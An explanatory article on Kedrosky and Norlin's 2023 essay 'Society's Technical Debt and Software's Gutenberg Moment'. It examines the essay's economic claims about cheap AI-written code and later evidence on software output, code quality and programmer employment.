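# "Society's Technical Debt and Software's Gutenberg Moment": Paul Kedrosky and Eric Norlin's 2023 essay on cheap software

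## What is the essay, and what does it mean by technical debt?

*Society's Technical Debt and Software's Gutenberg Moment* is an essay about the price of software. The venture investors Paul Kedrosky and Eric Norlin published it on 21 March 2023 in *Irregular Ideas*, the newsletter of their fund, SK Ventures. They argued that programmers had been so expensive for so long that the world had far less software than it could use. They called this shortfall "technical debt", and they argued that large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code that can write both on request, were about to make up for it by making code very cheap. Software engineers had already been using the phrase "technical debt" to mean something else for some thirty years, as one of the essay's first critics pointed out to them.

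### The authors and their moment

Kedrosky and Norlin are the managing partners of SK Ventures, which invests in early-stage companies. Kedrosky has a first degree in engineering and a doctorate in the economics of technology, according to his biography on Edge. He worked as a technology analyst at a brokerage before he became an investor. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists him as a research affiliate, but in his biography for a 2023 Milken Institute event he described himself as a "research fellow" there, working on AI and the future of work. Norlin started organising technology conferences in 1999, according to SK Ventures, and later moved into investing.

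Kedrosky and Norlin had a financial stake in the essay's forecast of a burst of new software, because their fund earns its return when young companies grow. But cheap software could also hurt the fund's investments, since anyone could copy a young company's program for pennies. Their stake is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to dismiss it.

The timing explains some of the tone. OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model on 14 March, a week earlier, and its chatbot ChatGPT was less than four months old. *Irregular Ideas* had carried nothing since November 2022. Then Kedrosky and Norlin put out four posts in eleven days. Two days after the essay came "ChatGPT, AI, and the Future of Work". On 29 March they responded to a report by the bank Goldman Sachs, whose headline figure was that generative AI could affect more than 300 million jobs worldwide. (By August they were writing under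 the title "AI Isn't Good Enough".)

The last of the March posts, *AI, Mass Evolution, and Weickian Loops*, builds on the essay. In it, Kedrosky and Norlin observed that the first programs on any new platform tend to be "wrappers", thin layers over something that already exists, as early internet mail programs were over Unix mail. More complex programs follow as developers learn how people use the first ones. Kedrosky and Norlin expected this to happen faster with AI, because coding costs had collapsed and users could now watch and build on each other's attempts in real time. Their example was the image generator Midjourney, whose users typed requests in a shared chat room and adapted what they saw there.

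Kedrosky and Norlin also saw a drawback. They expected AI programs to come and go, and applications to seem "more transient than ever". They compared this to reptile evolution, in which the group that evolved slowly gave rise to today's lizards and snakes, while the group that evolved quickly has one survivor, the tuatara of New Zealand. However, a program that people soon discard causes fewer maintenance problems than one they keep.

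### What they claimed

Kedrosky and Norlin summarise their thesis in the abstract. They claim that each wave of innovation began when something expensive became "cheap enough to waste", as processors, storage and bandwidth did. They also claim that software has been too complex and expensive to produce, so for decades people have made less of it than society needed. From these two claims, they conclude that the cost of producing software is about to collapse, that the accumulated shortage will shrink across the whole economy, and that a wave of innovation will follow. The essay also gives an economic argument for why a lower price would lead to so much more software.

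The programs they had in mind were often tiny. In one example they asked an AI model for Python code that would open a text file, delete every emoji but one, and save the file. They called this trivial, boring and stupid, but it interested them because a small group of people would find such a script too easy to mention, while a much larger group would have thought they couldn't write it. They went further and wrote that the same technology could produce almost any sort of code, up to an entire mobile app that might otherwise cost $20,000 to $50,000.

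The title refers to Johannes Gutenberg, who began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Kedrosky and Norlin compared programmers to scribes before the press, as a small, expensive group through whom everything has to pass. They wrote that once anybody can produce software about as easily as speaking, the scholarly, creative and economic barriers to making things will fall away, and imagination will become the main limit. They called this claim an exaggeration, "but only a modest one".

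The Gutenberg comparison fits who gets to take part better than it fits how the change happens. Gutenberg made books cheap to copy, but somebody still had to write them. A finished program already cost almost nothing to copy and send, and the expense lay in writing it, which LLMs could make cheap. A closer parallel would be a press that also drafted the text. That would be a more radical machine than Gutenberg's, and somebody would need to check its drafts.

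Kedrosky and Norlin wrote that the size of the shortage was "not knowable" but that it could not be small. They also noted that enthusiasm for AI had risen every decade or two, then faded when the technology fell short of the claims made for it.

### What engineers mean by technical debt

The phrase goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who worked in the early 1990s on WyCASH+, a program that helped institutions such as pension funds and banks manage short-term securities. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report for a conference on object-oriented programming, Cunningham (1992) compared releasing a first version of a program to borrowing money, writing that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt is useful because the program reaches its users sooner, provided the programmers soon pay it back by rewriting what they got slightly wrong. If they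 don't, every minute they spend working around the not-quite-right code counts as interest, and enough interest can bring a whole engineering organisation to a halt.

Cunningham explained the metaphor's origin in a 2009 talk, which is transcribed on Speaker Deck. He had needed to tell his boss why the team kept reworking code that already ran, and he chose a financial analogy because the product was financial software. As the team worked, it came to understand the financial objects in the program better. If the programmers left the code as it was, the mismatch between the program and what they now knew would keep slowing them down. The original idea was therefore about code that had fallen behind its makers' understanding, more than about careless work.

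The term later came to cover most kinds of defect that make a program hard to change. In *Technical Debt* (2019), Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, gives the example of a program with a confusing structure. Adding a feature takes six days but would take four if the structure were clear. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days it would take to clean up the structure are the principal.

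Whether to clean up the code first depends on how much work is coming. For one feature, cleaning first takes nine days and working around the mess takes six, so the cleanup isn't worth it. For three similar features, cleaning first takes seventeen days (five for the cleanup and four for each feature), against eighteen without it. Fowler warns that real teams can't measure any of these quantities well. He also points out a limit of the debt metaphor. Interest on a bank loan builds up as time passes, but messy code adds work only when somebody has to change it, so terrible code that nobody needs to touch adds none.

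*The fragility of software*, a 2014 post, had already applied the phrase to society as a whole. It reported that most of the programs its writer had run a year or two earlier no longer worked, and neither did some of the things made with them, while school notebooks from thirty years before were still readable. It concluded that people should think about keeping technical debt down across society, not only inside companies. The post used the term in the engineers' sense, for a problem that comes from having a lot of software, whereas Kedrosky and Norlin used nearly the same words for the problem of having too little.

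### The objection to the essay's usage

About a week after the essay appeared, a blogger who assesses technical debt for a living published *Paul Kedrosky & Eric Norlin of SKV know nothing about software* on the blog Smart People I Know. The critic objected to their use of the term, writing, "Technical debt is not a lack of software supply." The post quoted Wikipedia's definition, the implied cost of future rework after choosing an easy but limited solution over a better and slower one, and the critic remarked that even Wikipedia was more accurate than the two investors.

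The critic is right about what "technical debt" means. Debt in Cunningham's sense applies to existing code. A program that nobody wrote has no structure to tidy and needs no rework.

Still, the essay's use of the term has some merit. A clerk who copies figures by hand every month, because nobody has written a program to do it, regularly loses time to work that somebody put off, and that looks a bit like interest. But the two kinds of debt need different remedies. Writing more software reduces the shortage, but somebody still has to go back and fix the existing bad code, and the new software may well add more of it.

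An imaginary town office has ten monthly chores that staff do by hand, such as matching licence payments to the register or sending out permit reminders. Each chore takes three hours, so together they take 360 hours a year. One clerk spends a week using a chatbot to create ten small programs that do all of these chores. In the essay's sense, the town's technical debt has fallen by ten programs.

A year later the bank changes the layout of the payment file it sends. Four of the ten programs read that file, each in its own way, because the clerk asked for them on different days. Each takes three hours to repair, for a total of twelve. A programmer who had planned the programs together would have written the code that reads the file once, and could have repaired it in three hours. The nine extra hours are interest, in Fowler's sense, on a debt the office took on with the programs.

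The town is still far better off on these numbers, so technical debt in the engineers' sense can rise while everybody gains. The town benefits less if the clerk has left and nobody else understands the programs, or if one of them has been miscalculating late fees since March.

The critic predicted an "explosion of technical debt" once AI could write correct, nontrivial code. People would generate large amounts of code that appeared to solve their problem but that they did not understand, and years later others would have to work out why it worked as it did. Both this prediction and the essay's were forecasts, and in March 2023 neither side had data.

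The interest on this debt depends largely on whether people keep the programs. Code that someone uses once and deletes accrues none, and Kedrosky and Norlin clearly expected a lot of code to be disposable, since they wrote of software cheap enough to waste. But small tools often become permanent once a monthly routine relies on them. Fowler's harmless code that nobody touches is also rarer than it sounds, because the systems around a program change even when the program doesn't, as happened when the town's bank altered its file.

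None of this refutes the claim that the world has too little software. Kedrosky and Norlin could replace "technical debt" with "unmet demand" without changing their two premises. But their prediction that "this technical debt is about to contract" could be true in their sense and false in the engineers' sense, even in the same office in the same year, so each sense has to be checked separately.

### The first readers

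Two days after publication, Kedrosky and Norlin told their readers that the essay had brought in quite a few subscribers. Feld (2023), in *when llms collide with software development and economics*, called the essay "interesting and important", reprinted the abstract and urged people to read the rest. Brad Feld, a venture investor with a widely read blog, was not a disinterested reader, since he had listed SK Ventures in 2020 among the funds his firm had invested in.

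The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a closely followed blog about LLMs, quoted most of the essay's abstract there on 27 March under the tag "technical-debt". He added no comment, so the quotation doesn't show that he agreed with it. That July, he used the same tag when he recommended a long post by Avery Pennarun on how to borrow and repay technical debt wisely. Pennarun uses the phrase in its ordinary engineering sense, so the tag covers both that sense and the essay's.

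The critic at Smart People I Know replied to the essay because several people the critic followed had liked it, and because it "seemed influential and un-countered". That was one reader's impression from one circle, within days of publication. Together with a recommendation from an investor in the fund and a quotation without comment, it shows that the essay spread quickly among people who write about technology online, but there is little evidence here that it influenced anyone else.

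## Why would cheaper code lead to much more software?

Kedrosky and Norlin start from the abstract's two premises, that cheapness invites waste and that high wages have caused a shortage of software, and add three claims. LLMs are good at writing code because code is predictable and follows a strict grammar. The cost of producing software will therefore fall towards zero, which may itself create new demand. Output will then grow enormously. The forecast depends least on the claim about wages, which is also the weakest of the five.

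### Cheap enough to waste

In the essay, people "waste" a resource when they use it for things that wouldn't have justified the old price. People used to delete photographs because storage was expensive, but now they keep ten blurry copies of the same one, and whole businesses depend on that habit. Kedrosky and Norlin thought people had begun to waste AI in the same way by March 2023, since they were already using it for school essays.

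Processors, storage and bandwidth fit the pattern, but they were chosen in hindsight, so they can't show that every wave of innovation began when something expensive became cheap. Hardware is also an imperfect guide to software, because programs aren't interchangeable the way gigabytes are. A dentist has no use for a program that matches licence payments.

There are closer precedents within programming. In *The Efficiency Paradox*, Addy Osmani (2025) argued that people wrote far more software each time writing it became easier, as when high-level languages replaced assembly language (instructions close to the processor's own), when frameworks supplied ready-made parts, and when cloud companies took over running servers. Computers were also getting cheaper and the internet was spreading over much of the same period, so easier programming doesn't explain all of the growth, but the history still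 gives the essay's argument some support.

One of the essay's charts compared software engineers with hardware. *Paul Kedrosky & Eric Norlin of SKV know nothing about software* objected that most people buy software, not engineers, and that some software had already become free. It pointed out that Netscape sold its web server for $10,000 in the 1990s, while today anyone can download a web server for free. This is true, but free software only helps people whose problem someone else has already solved, and the essay is about programs that nobody has written.

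### High wages and missing software

Kedrosky and Norlin granted that markets have a clearing price, at which buyers want as much as sellers offer. But they claimed that a sector produces less than is "societally desirable" when its wages stay above those for comparable jobs elsewhere.

High wages alone don't mean that too little software gets written. Suppose a program to sort a shop's invoices would take $5,000 of a programmer's time and save the shop $3,000. The shop doesn't buy it, and that is the right outcome if the programmer can do $5,000 worth of good somewhere else. Plenty of programs go unwritten for this reason even when the market works well. To show underproduction, Kedrosky and Norlin would need to identify a market failure, meaning something that stops people from making deals that would leave everybody better off.

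Some obstacles do keep useful software from being written or sold. If fifty towns could each save $3,000 with the same permit program, and the program cost $20,000 to write, the towns would save $150,000 together, but no single town would pay for it. A software company could write the program and sell copies, but any price it charges may keep out a few towns, even though serving one more costs almost nothing. A company with no rivals can charge more, which keeps out more towns. Barriers to supply are harder to find. Nobody needs a licence to program, although training takes a long time and visa rules stop many programmers from working where wages are highest.

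High development costs also affect which programs exist. The software researcher Geoffrey Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), observed that when code is expensive, it makes sense to develop a program centrally and distribute it to everyone. The fifty towns therefore get the features most of them want, and each town puts up with the rest. Litt thinks that if code became a hundred times cheaper, building would often make more sense than buying. A $50,000 custom program would then cost $500, which is less than many software subscriptions.

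Slashdot's *Has the AI Disruption Arrived* gives a more recent version of the underproduction claim. It quotes a software maker who believes that millions or even billions of useful products don't exist because people who want them for their jobs can't find the budget and make do with spreadsheets. This is plausible, but the budget may be missing either because a program isn't worth its price or because it is worth the price and the person who would benefit doesn't control the money. Only the second case is a failure, and nobody has counted how often each occurs.

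The remark about wages resembles the economist William Baumol's idea of cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, yet the players' pay has risen because they would otherwise leave for industries where output per worker has grown. Roblog's *A chronic case of cost disease* (2021) makes the same comparison for the years from 1930 to 1960, when making a car or a radio came to take far less labour, while marking an essay or performing an operation took as long as before. Kedrosky and Norlin described software similarly, as an industry with high costs and low productivity where people still type out code on keyboards.

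However, the cost disease explains why something is expensive without showing that people buy too little of it. Programmers are also an odd case of the cost disease, because a program can serve millions of people while a quartet plays to one hall at a time.

Baumol's idea is more useful for predicting what might happen next. The economist Melissa Thomasson estimated in an interview with Marketplace (2024) that ChatGPT had saved her a couple of hours on unfamiliar code. If that becomes normal, coding will grow more productive, as car-making has, and the parts of a software project that still need a person's time, such as interviewing the customer, will make up a growing share of the cost.

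The critic also thought the essay's assumptions about costs were out of date. Much of the world's programming had moved to countries with lower wages, especially India, so companies outside Silicon Valley had already made the savings. The critic gave no figures, but the general point is fair, and it weakens any argument based on Californian salaries.

LLMs are far cheaper still, though. In *The industrialization of IT* (2025), the newsletter writer benn calculated that an entry-level engineer in San Francisco costs an employer about $250,000 a year, including benefits and taxes. At the prices benn quoted for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model could read about 5,000 lines of code and write 500 more for roughly 11 cents. If the engineer works 2,000 hours a year, 11 cents buys about three seconds of their time, or half a minute from an engineer elsewhere who costs a tenth as much. The comparison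 leaves out the time spent deciding what to ask for and checking the result, and most of the critic's other objections are about that time.

Kedrosky and Norlin's forecast can be right even if they are wrong about underproduction, because people generally buy more of something when it gets cheaper. But the market failure matters for their claim that society had built up a technical debt.

### Predictable and grammatical work

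An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, so it should do well on work that follows strict rules and has left many examples to learn from. A chart in the essay classifies software engineers' work as both predictable and grammatical. Kedrosky and Norlin concluded that LLMs were "a missile aimed, however unintentionally, directly at software production itself".

Axios' *AI changes the software-making game* (2023) quoted that line six days later and described work that fits it. A developer connecting two programs normally studies how each one accepts requests, then writes "glue code" between them. OpenAI had just released plugins that linked ChatGPT to services such as Expedia and OpenTable. To make a plugin, a company described its service to the model in English, and the model worked out the rest. Kedrosky and Norlin had given a similar example, saying that linking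 several web services might previously have cost $10,000 on the freelance marketplace Upwork.

The only program Kedrosky and Norlin showed was the script to remove every emoji but one, and it didn't work. They told sceptical readers that it "works fine". Reamsnyder (2023), in *ChatGPT can’t write code (…yet?)*, went through it line by line and found that it would erase the whole file. The script checks one character at a time and deletes any that isn't on a list of things to keep. The only item on the list is a shrugging figure made of nine characters, which no single character can match. The script therefore deletes everything and saves the empty result over the original.

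ChatGPT had also explained the script to Kedrosky and Norlin in terms of how computers encode characters, and they called its method "damn clever". The explanation was partly accurate, which made the mistake harder to spot.

The critic missed this error despite having warned about errors of this kind. A novice can check generated code only by running it, and lacks the skill to fix it if it's wrong. Careful prompting might help, but the critic thought that a prompt precise enough to produce a complicated program would itself be a kind of code.

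Models are improving, and people can test a program on a spare copy of their file. They would notice at once if the document opened blank, but not if the program calculated late fees slightly wrong. Even professional tests miss errors. Jackson and Meng (2026), in *challenges of AI-based software development*, describe a benchmark of 2,294 real programming problems and a 2025 follow-up study, which found that 31% of the patches marked as correct had passed only because the tests were incomplete. The models in that study are old now, so the figure is a poor guide to how often today's models fail, but it does show that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

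The critic's main complaint was that the chart left out the work that comes before coding, which is finding out what users need and designing a system around it. The critic put this work in the opposite corner of the chart, with the disordered and ad hoc. In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Daniel Berry recounts a proverbial story he tells his students, in which a boss orders the programmers to start coding while the boss goes to ask the customer what they want. With an LLM, those programmers would build the wrong thing much sooner, because they still wouldn't know what the customer wanted.

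However, building the wrong thing matters less when it costs very little. A customer who can't describe what they want may know it when they see it, so three quick attempts could replace a long interview. And if the user is also the programmer, much of the work of gathering requirements disappears. For example, a clerk who has matched licence payments by hand for years already knows which ones cause trouble.

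This works much better for a clerk's script than for a hospital's records system, where hundreds of people need different things and a mistake can hurt someone. Two engineers who built the core of the AI agent OpenClaw warned in The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming* that programmers were prompting an AI instead of doing the hard work of design and testing, and that the resulting software wouldn't last.

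### A price near zero

Kedrosky and Norlin expected the clearing price of software production to fall towards zero, as they thought the price of storage had. The critic replied that companies pay nothing to license good open-source programs but still pay for computers to run them and people to look after them, and that bad programs need more of both. If AI made code free, the critic argued, the cost would shift elsewhere.

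The programmer James Shore, whom Willison (2026) quoted, calculated a team's maintenance cost as the amount of code it has multiplied by the cost of maintaining each piece. If an AI tool doubles the team's output and each piece costs as much to maintain as before, the total cost doubles. If the generated code is also twice as hard to maintain, the total quadruples. Shore concluded that a team that writes code twice as fast must halve the maintenance cost of each piece, or it has traded a temporary gain in speed for a permanent burden.

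This limits how many programs a team of fixed size can maintain. Suppose ten people can each keep twenty programs working. Once they have 200 programs, maintenance takes up all their time. A tool that only speeds up writing code gets them to 200 sooner. To add more programs after that, they have to make repairs faster, hire someone, or discard old programs.

The limit doesn't apply to disposable scripts, and Shore's rule is too strict for a growing business, which can afford higher maintenance costs if the extra programs earn more than they cost to maintain. LLMs can repair code as well as write it, though how much that lowers maintenance costs would have to be measured.

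Kedrosky and Norlin also made a more unusual claim about price, that technology often confounds the standard diagram of supply and demand because more supply sometimes leads to more demand. They meant that people come to want more, whereas a lower price ordinarily makes people buy more while their wants stay the same. This could happen with software, since each program gives other programs something to connect to. Ten web services can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Most of those pairs would be pointless, but the number of useful links could still grow faster than the number of services.

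Kent Beck argued in *Programming deflation* that falling prices can also reduce demand, because buyers who expect programs to be cheaper next year have a reason to wait. He thought the urge to try things now would often win, because experiments cost so little. He expected the difficulty to move from writing code to making many cheap pieces of software work together and deciding which ones are worth having. The 4,950 pairs therefore create integration work as well as demand.

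### How much more software?

How far output rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. A simple formula for this is

Q = A × P^(−e)

where Q is the amount of software people buy, P is its price, A is a constant for the size of the market and e is the elasticity. If e is 1, a fall in price leaves total spending unchanged. Below 1, spending shrinks as software gets cheaper. Above 1, it grows, an outcome that people often call Jevons' paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

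The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens when the cost of coding falls by 90%, assuming that sellers pass on the whole saving and e stays constant.

| Coding as a share of total cost | e | Fall in total cost | Amount of software | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 90% | 3.2 times as much | 68% less |
| 100% | 1.5 | 90% | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 90% | 1.5 | 81% | 12 times as much | 2.3 times as much |
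| 30% | 1.5 | 27% | 1.6 times as much | 17% more |

A 90% fall in cost is a plausible figure. Conffab's *Has the cost of building software just dropped 90%?* (2025) asked whether it had already happened, and also found enormous value in having a person check the AI's work.

The elasticity makes a tenfold difference between the first two rows, and Kedrosky and Norlin didn't estimate it. The last row weakens their case most, because it assumes a generous elasticity and output still rises by only 60% if coding is 30% of the total cost, as the critic argues. Even if code became free, the total cost would fall by 30% and output would reach only 1.7 times its old level. The explosion they predicted is therefore much more likely for small personal tools, where writing the code is nearly the whole job, than for large systems that need years of design, testing and support.

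Kedrosky and Norlin went further and suggested that growth "may be geometric", because they thought the shortage was large. But a large shortage only shows how far output could rise, not how fast. Geometric growth means output multiplies by the same factor every period, while a single fall in price raises output only once. For output to keep multiplying, the price has to keep falling or software has to keep creating demand for more software. If the total price halved every year and e stayed at 1.5, output would multiply by 2.8 each year. If only the coding part halved each year, and coding started at 30% of the total, growth would slow every year and output would level off just below the same 1.7 times its starting level.

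## Has software become cheaper and more plentiful, and has technical debt shrunk?

Code is far cheaper to write than it was in March 2023, and people write much more of it, as Kedrosky and Norlin predicted. The use of software has grown much less than the supply. Projects that adopt AI tools tend to accumulate technical debt in the engineers' sense. The essay uses the term for society's overall shortage of software, which nobody appears to have measured.

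### The cost of making software

When the essay appeared, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, could handle software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The highest estimate since then is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026, but METR's measurements aren't reliable above sixteen hours. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) calculated from METR's data that the length of the tasks models could handle had doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

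METR counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which is a low bar for anyone who has to rely on the result. At an 80% success rate, the same model could handle tasks of only about three hours. METR no longer updates the series, so it leaves out the stronger models released after April 2026.

Using AI models to write code has also become cheaper. On Aider, a set of programming problems for testing models, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of them cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later, a 39-fold drop, according to Malo and colleagues. Recent models can also build much of a small web application from a short description. Nine of them scored between 86% and 92% on Vibe Code Bench, averaged over checks of what each application could do. An application can pass most of its checks and still have a broken login page, so the share of applications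 that worked completely is probably lower.

Controlled studies of human programmers have found much smaller gains. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. People still quote that result, but the tools tested are now nearly two years old. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges include zero.

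METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers wouldn't join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI saves the most time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, is consistent with this. It estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

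None of this gives a price for finished software. Malo and colleagues list the costs of building a program in-house: writing it, checking it, moving over from the old system, hosting it, maintaining it, and the expected cost of failures. The 39-fold drop is in the cost of writing the program. Code has become very cheap to write, as the essay predicted, but nobody has measured the full cost of a working, maintained program, so it's unclear how far the clearing price has moved towards zero.

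### How much software people make and use

GitHub is a website where many programmers store and share their code. Malo and colleagues found that its users uploaded code to public projects 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a usual annual rise of 15%. The number of new public repositories (project folders) rose by 67% in a year.

Software became more plentiful later than the essay's tone suggests. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, growth slowed in new packages, the reusable pieces of code that programmers publish for each other. It picked up after February 2025, when the first coding agents arrived. These are AI systems that can inspect a project, edit its files, run tests and correct their own work. New packages for the programming language Rust then grew by 123% a year, against 39% before ChatGPT. New Python packages grew by 23% a year,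 nearly back to their earlier rate of 26%. Spam and changes in the package registries' rules may have affected both counts.

Much of the new code never reaches a user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private by the time of the study. The table shows the rise in each developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted either autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or an agent that works alongside them. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

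| Weekly output | After autocomplete | After an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers with an agent changed more than eight times as much code and released 20% more software. When agents that work unattended are added, commits rose by 180% in total and releases by 30%.

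The comparison could be misleading if people adopt a new tool just as they start a busy stretch of work. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two products that contain no AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did. Some of the extra code may still be padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people do.

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the human work that follows the coding. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code and that work. At zero, extra code would add nothing to output without extra human work to match it. At any value below one, including 0.25, there is a limit to how much output can rise through more code from the agents alone. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the remaining steps are mechanical jobs that AI isn't good at, so the limit could rise as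 the tools improve.

An extreme case is the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and nine other well-known programs. Malo and colleagues report that its contributors and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in twelve days. According to the project's own plans, the typical application is about half ready for real work.

The App Store shows the same gap between supply and use. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that the number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% to nearly 600,000 in 2025. ("Vibe coding" means making a program by telling an AI what you want.) In the first half of 2026, the number of new apps doubled from a year earlier, while downloads grew by 2% (Mendes 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). TechSpot expects more than a million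 new apps in 2026, compared with the previous record of 890,000, which app makers reached in 2016 without AI.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones, but the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

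If phone users had been waiting for many missing apps, though, the new ones should have found more users than this. That counts against the essay's claim of a shortage in consumer software, where one was always least likely because a single app can serve millions of people. Kedrosky and Norlin were thinking more of small programs for particular people, and a script that a clerk runs once a month never appears in an app store.

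Surveys come closer to measuring those programs. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, which Malo and colleagues analysed, 77% of those who build software for their own organisation said they make small scripts, but only 19% said they were replacing something the organisation paid for. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents.

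National accounts show no such shift. Software that American firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. However, statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so that value doesn't change if the same developers write twice as many programs for the same salary.

There is less evidence on who makes the new programs. TechSpot attributes the App Store surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* says experienced developers are also releasing new apps more often, judging by the pitches MacStories receives. *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (The Star, 2026) profiles Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent five weeks on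 a prototype of a news reader he wouldn't otherwise have made, and two more preparing it for the store. It has had 1,300 downloads and made him about $500 in profit.

The essay predicted much more software, and that has proved correct at least since early 2025, but use of public apps hasn't risen to match. Nobody has measured how much people use private scripts or how many non-programmers write software, and testing the Gutenberg comparison would require those figures.

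### Whether technical debt has shrunk

The most careful study of technical debt in the engineers' sense is *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025, and compared their changes over time with those of 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted it. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month as they otherwise would have, but the increase disappeared after two months.

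The added technical debt persisted. Warnings from static analysis software, which scans code for likely faults, rose by 30%. Complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Duplicated code rose by 7%, too little to distinguish from chance.

He and colleagues found that technical debt could explain only part of the slowdown. Warnings would have had to increase about fivefold, or complexity about threefold, to cancel the gain in speed entirely. The researchers suspect that many developers got excited about Cursor, then became frustrated and gave it up. Projects that kept adjusting their Cursor settings kept some of the extra speed.

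Most of the new debt also came from having more code. Once He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. In Shore's terms, there was much more code, and each piece probably took slightly more upkeep. That is less alarming than a collapse in quality, but someone still has to maintain all the code.

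These projects used tools that are now old, and half of them had three contributors or fewer, but newer studies found effects in the same direction. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that autonomous agents sped up only the projects that were new to AI, while complexity and warnings rose in every setting. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents increased warnings by about 18% and complexity by 39%. It also reports a smaller loss of quality in projects whose developers had written rules for the agents to follow. Careful teams may simply be more likely to write such rules, but if the rules themselves help, they are an easy remedy. Malo and colleagues counted more than a million public files on GitHub that contain instructions of this kind.

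Agents can also reduce technical debt. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites research in which agents had contributed to testing in about 60% of the projects that used them, and good tests make old code safer to change. But a project counts toward that 60% even if agents contributed only one small test. None of these studies measured how much old code agents have tidied up or moved to newer systems, so how much they have reduced the debt is largely unknown. The reduction could be large, because agents have become good at long, well-defined jobs such as rewriting an old program in a modern language.

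The critic at Smart People I Know predicted an "explosion of technical debt", and got the direction right. A 30% or 40% rise within projects that adopt AI tools isn't an explosion by itself, but about 29% of GitHub repositories had taken up coding agents by February 2026, according to an estimate that *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* cites, and the number of repositories is growing quickly. The critic also feared that people would struggle to understand the generated code years later. Most of that code is less than two years old, so it's too early to check.

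Events haven't borne out the claim that technical debt, in the engineers' sense, was "about to contract". The essay uses the term to mean a shortage of software, and no published study seems to have tried to estimate the size of that shortage. Counting new programs won't show whether it has shrunk, because many of them replace something that people could already buy. The organisations that told McKinsey they had skipped a purchase may have saved money, but most of them probably ended up with software much like what they would have bought.

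Researchers could get a better measure by asking a sample of offices which tasks staff still do by hand, asking again two years later, and checking which new programs are still in use.

### Programmers' jobs and pay

Kedrosky and Norlin blamed the shortage on programmers' high wages, so both programmers' pay and their employment are worth checking. The best American data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the other group's rate. Experienced workers showed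 no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI to be the cause, and some of their own checks weaken the case that it is. When they compared only the most and least exposed fifths, the difference was about 18 percentage points, but it halved once they accounted for the share of people with degrees in each occupation. The gap is also larger in their payroll records than in national surveys.

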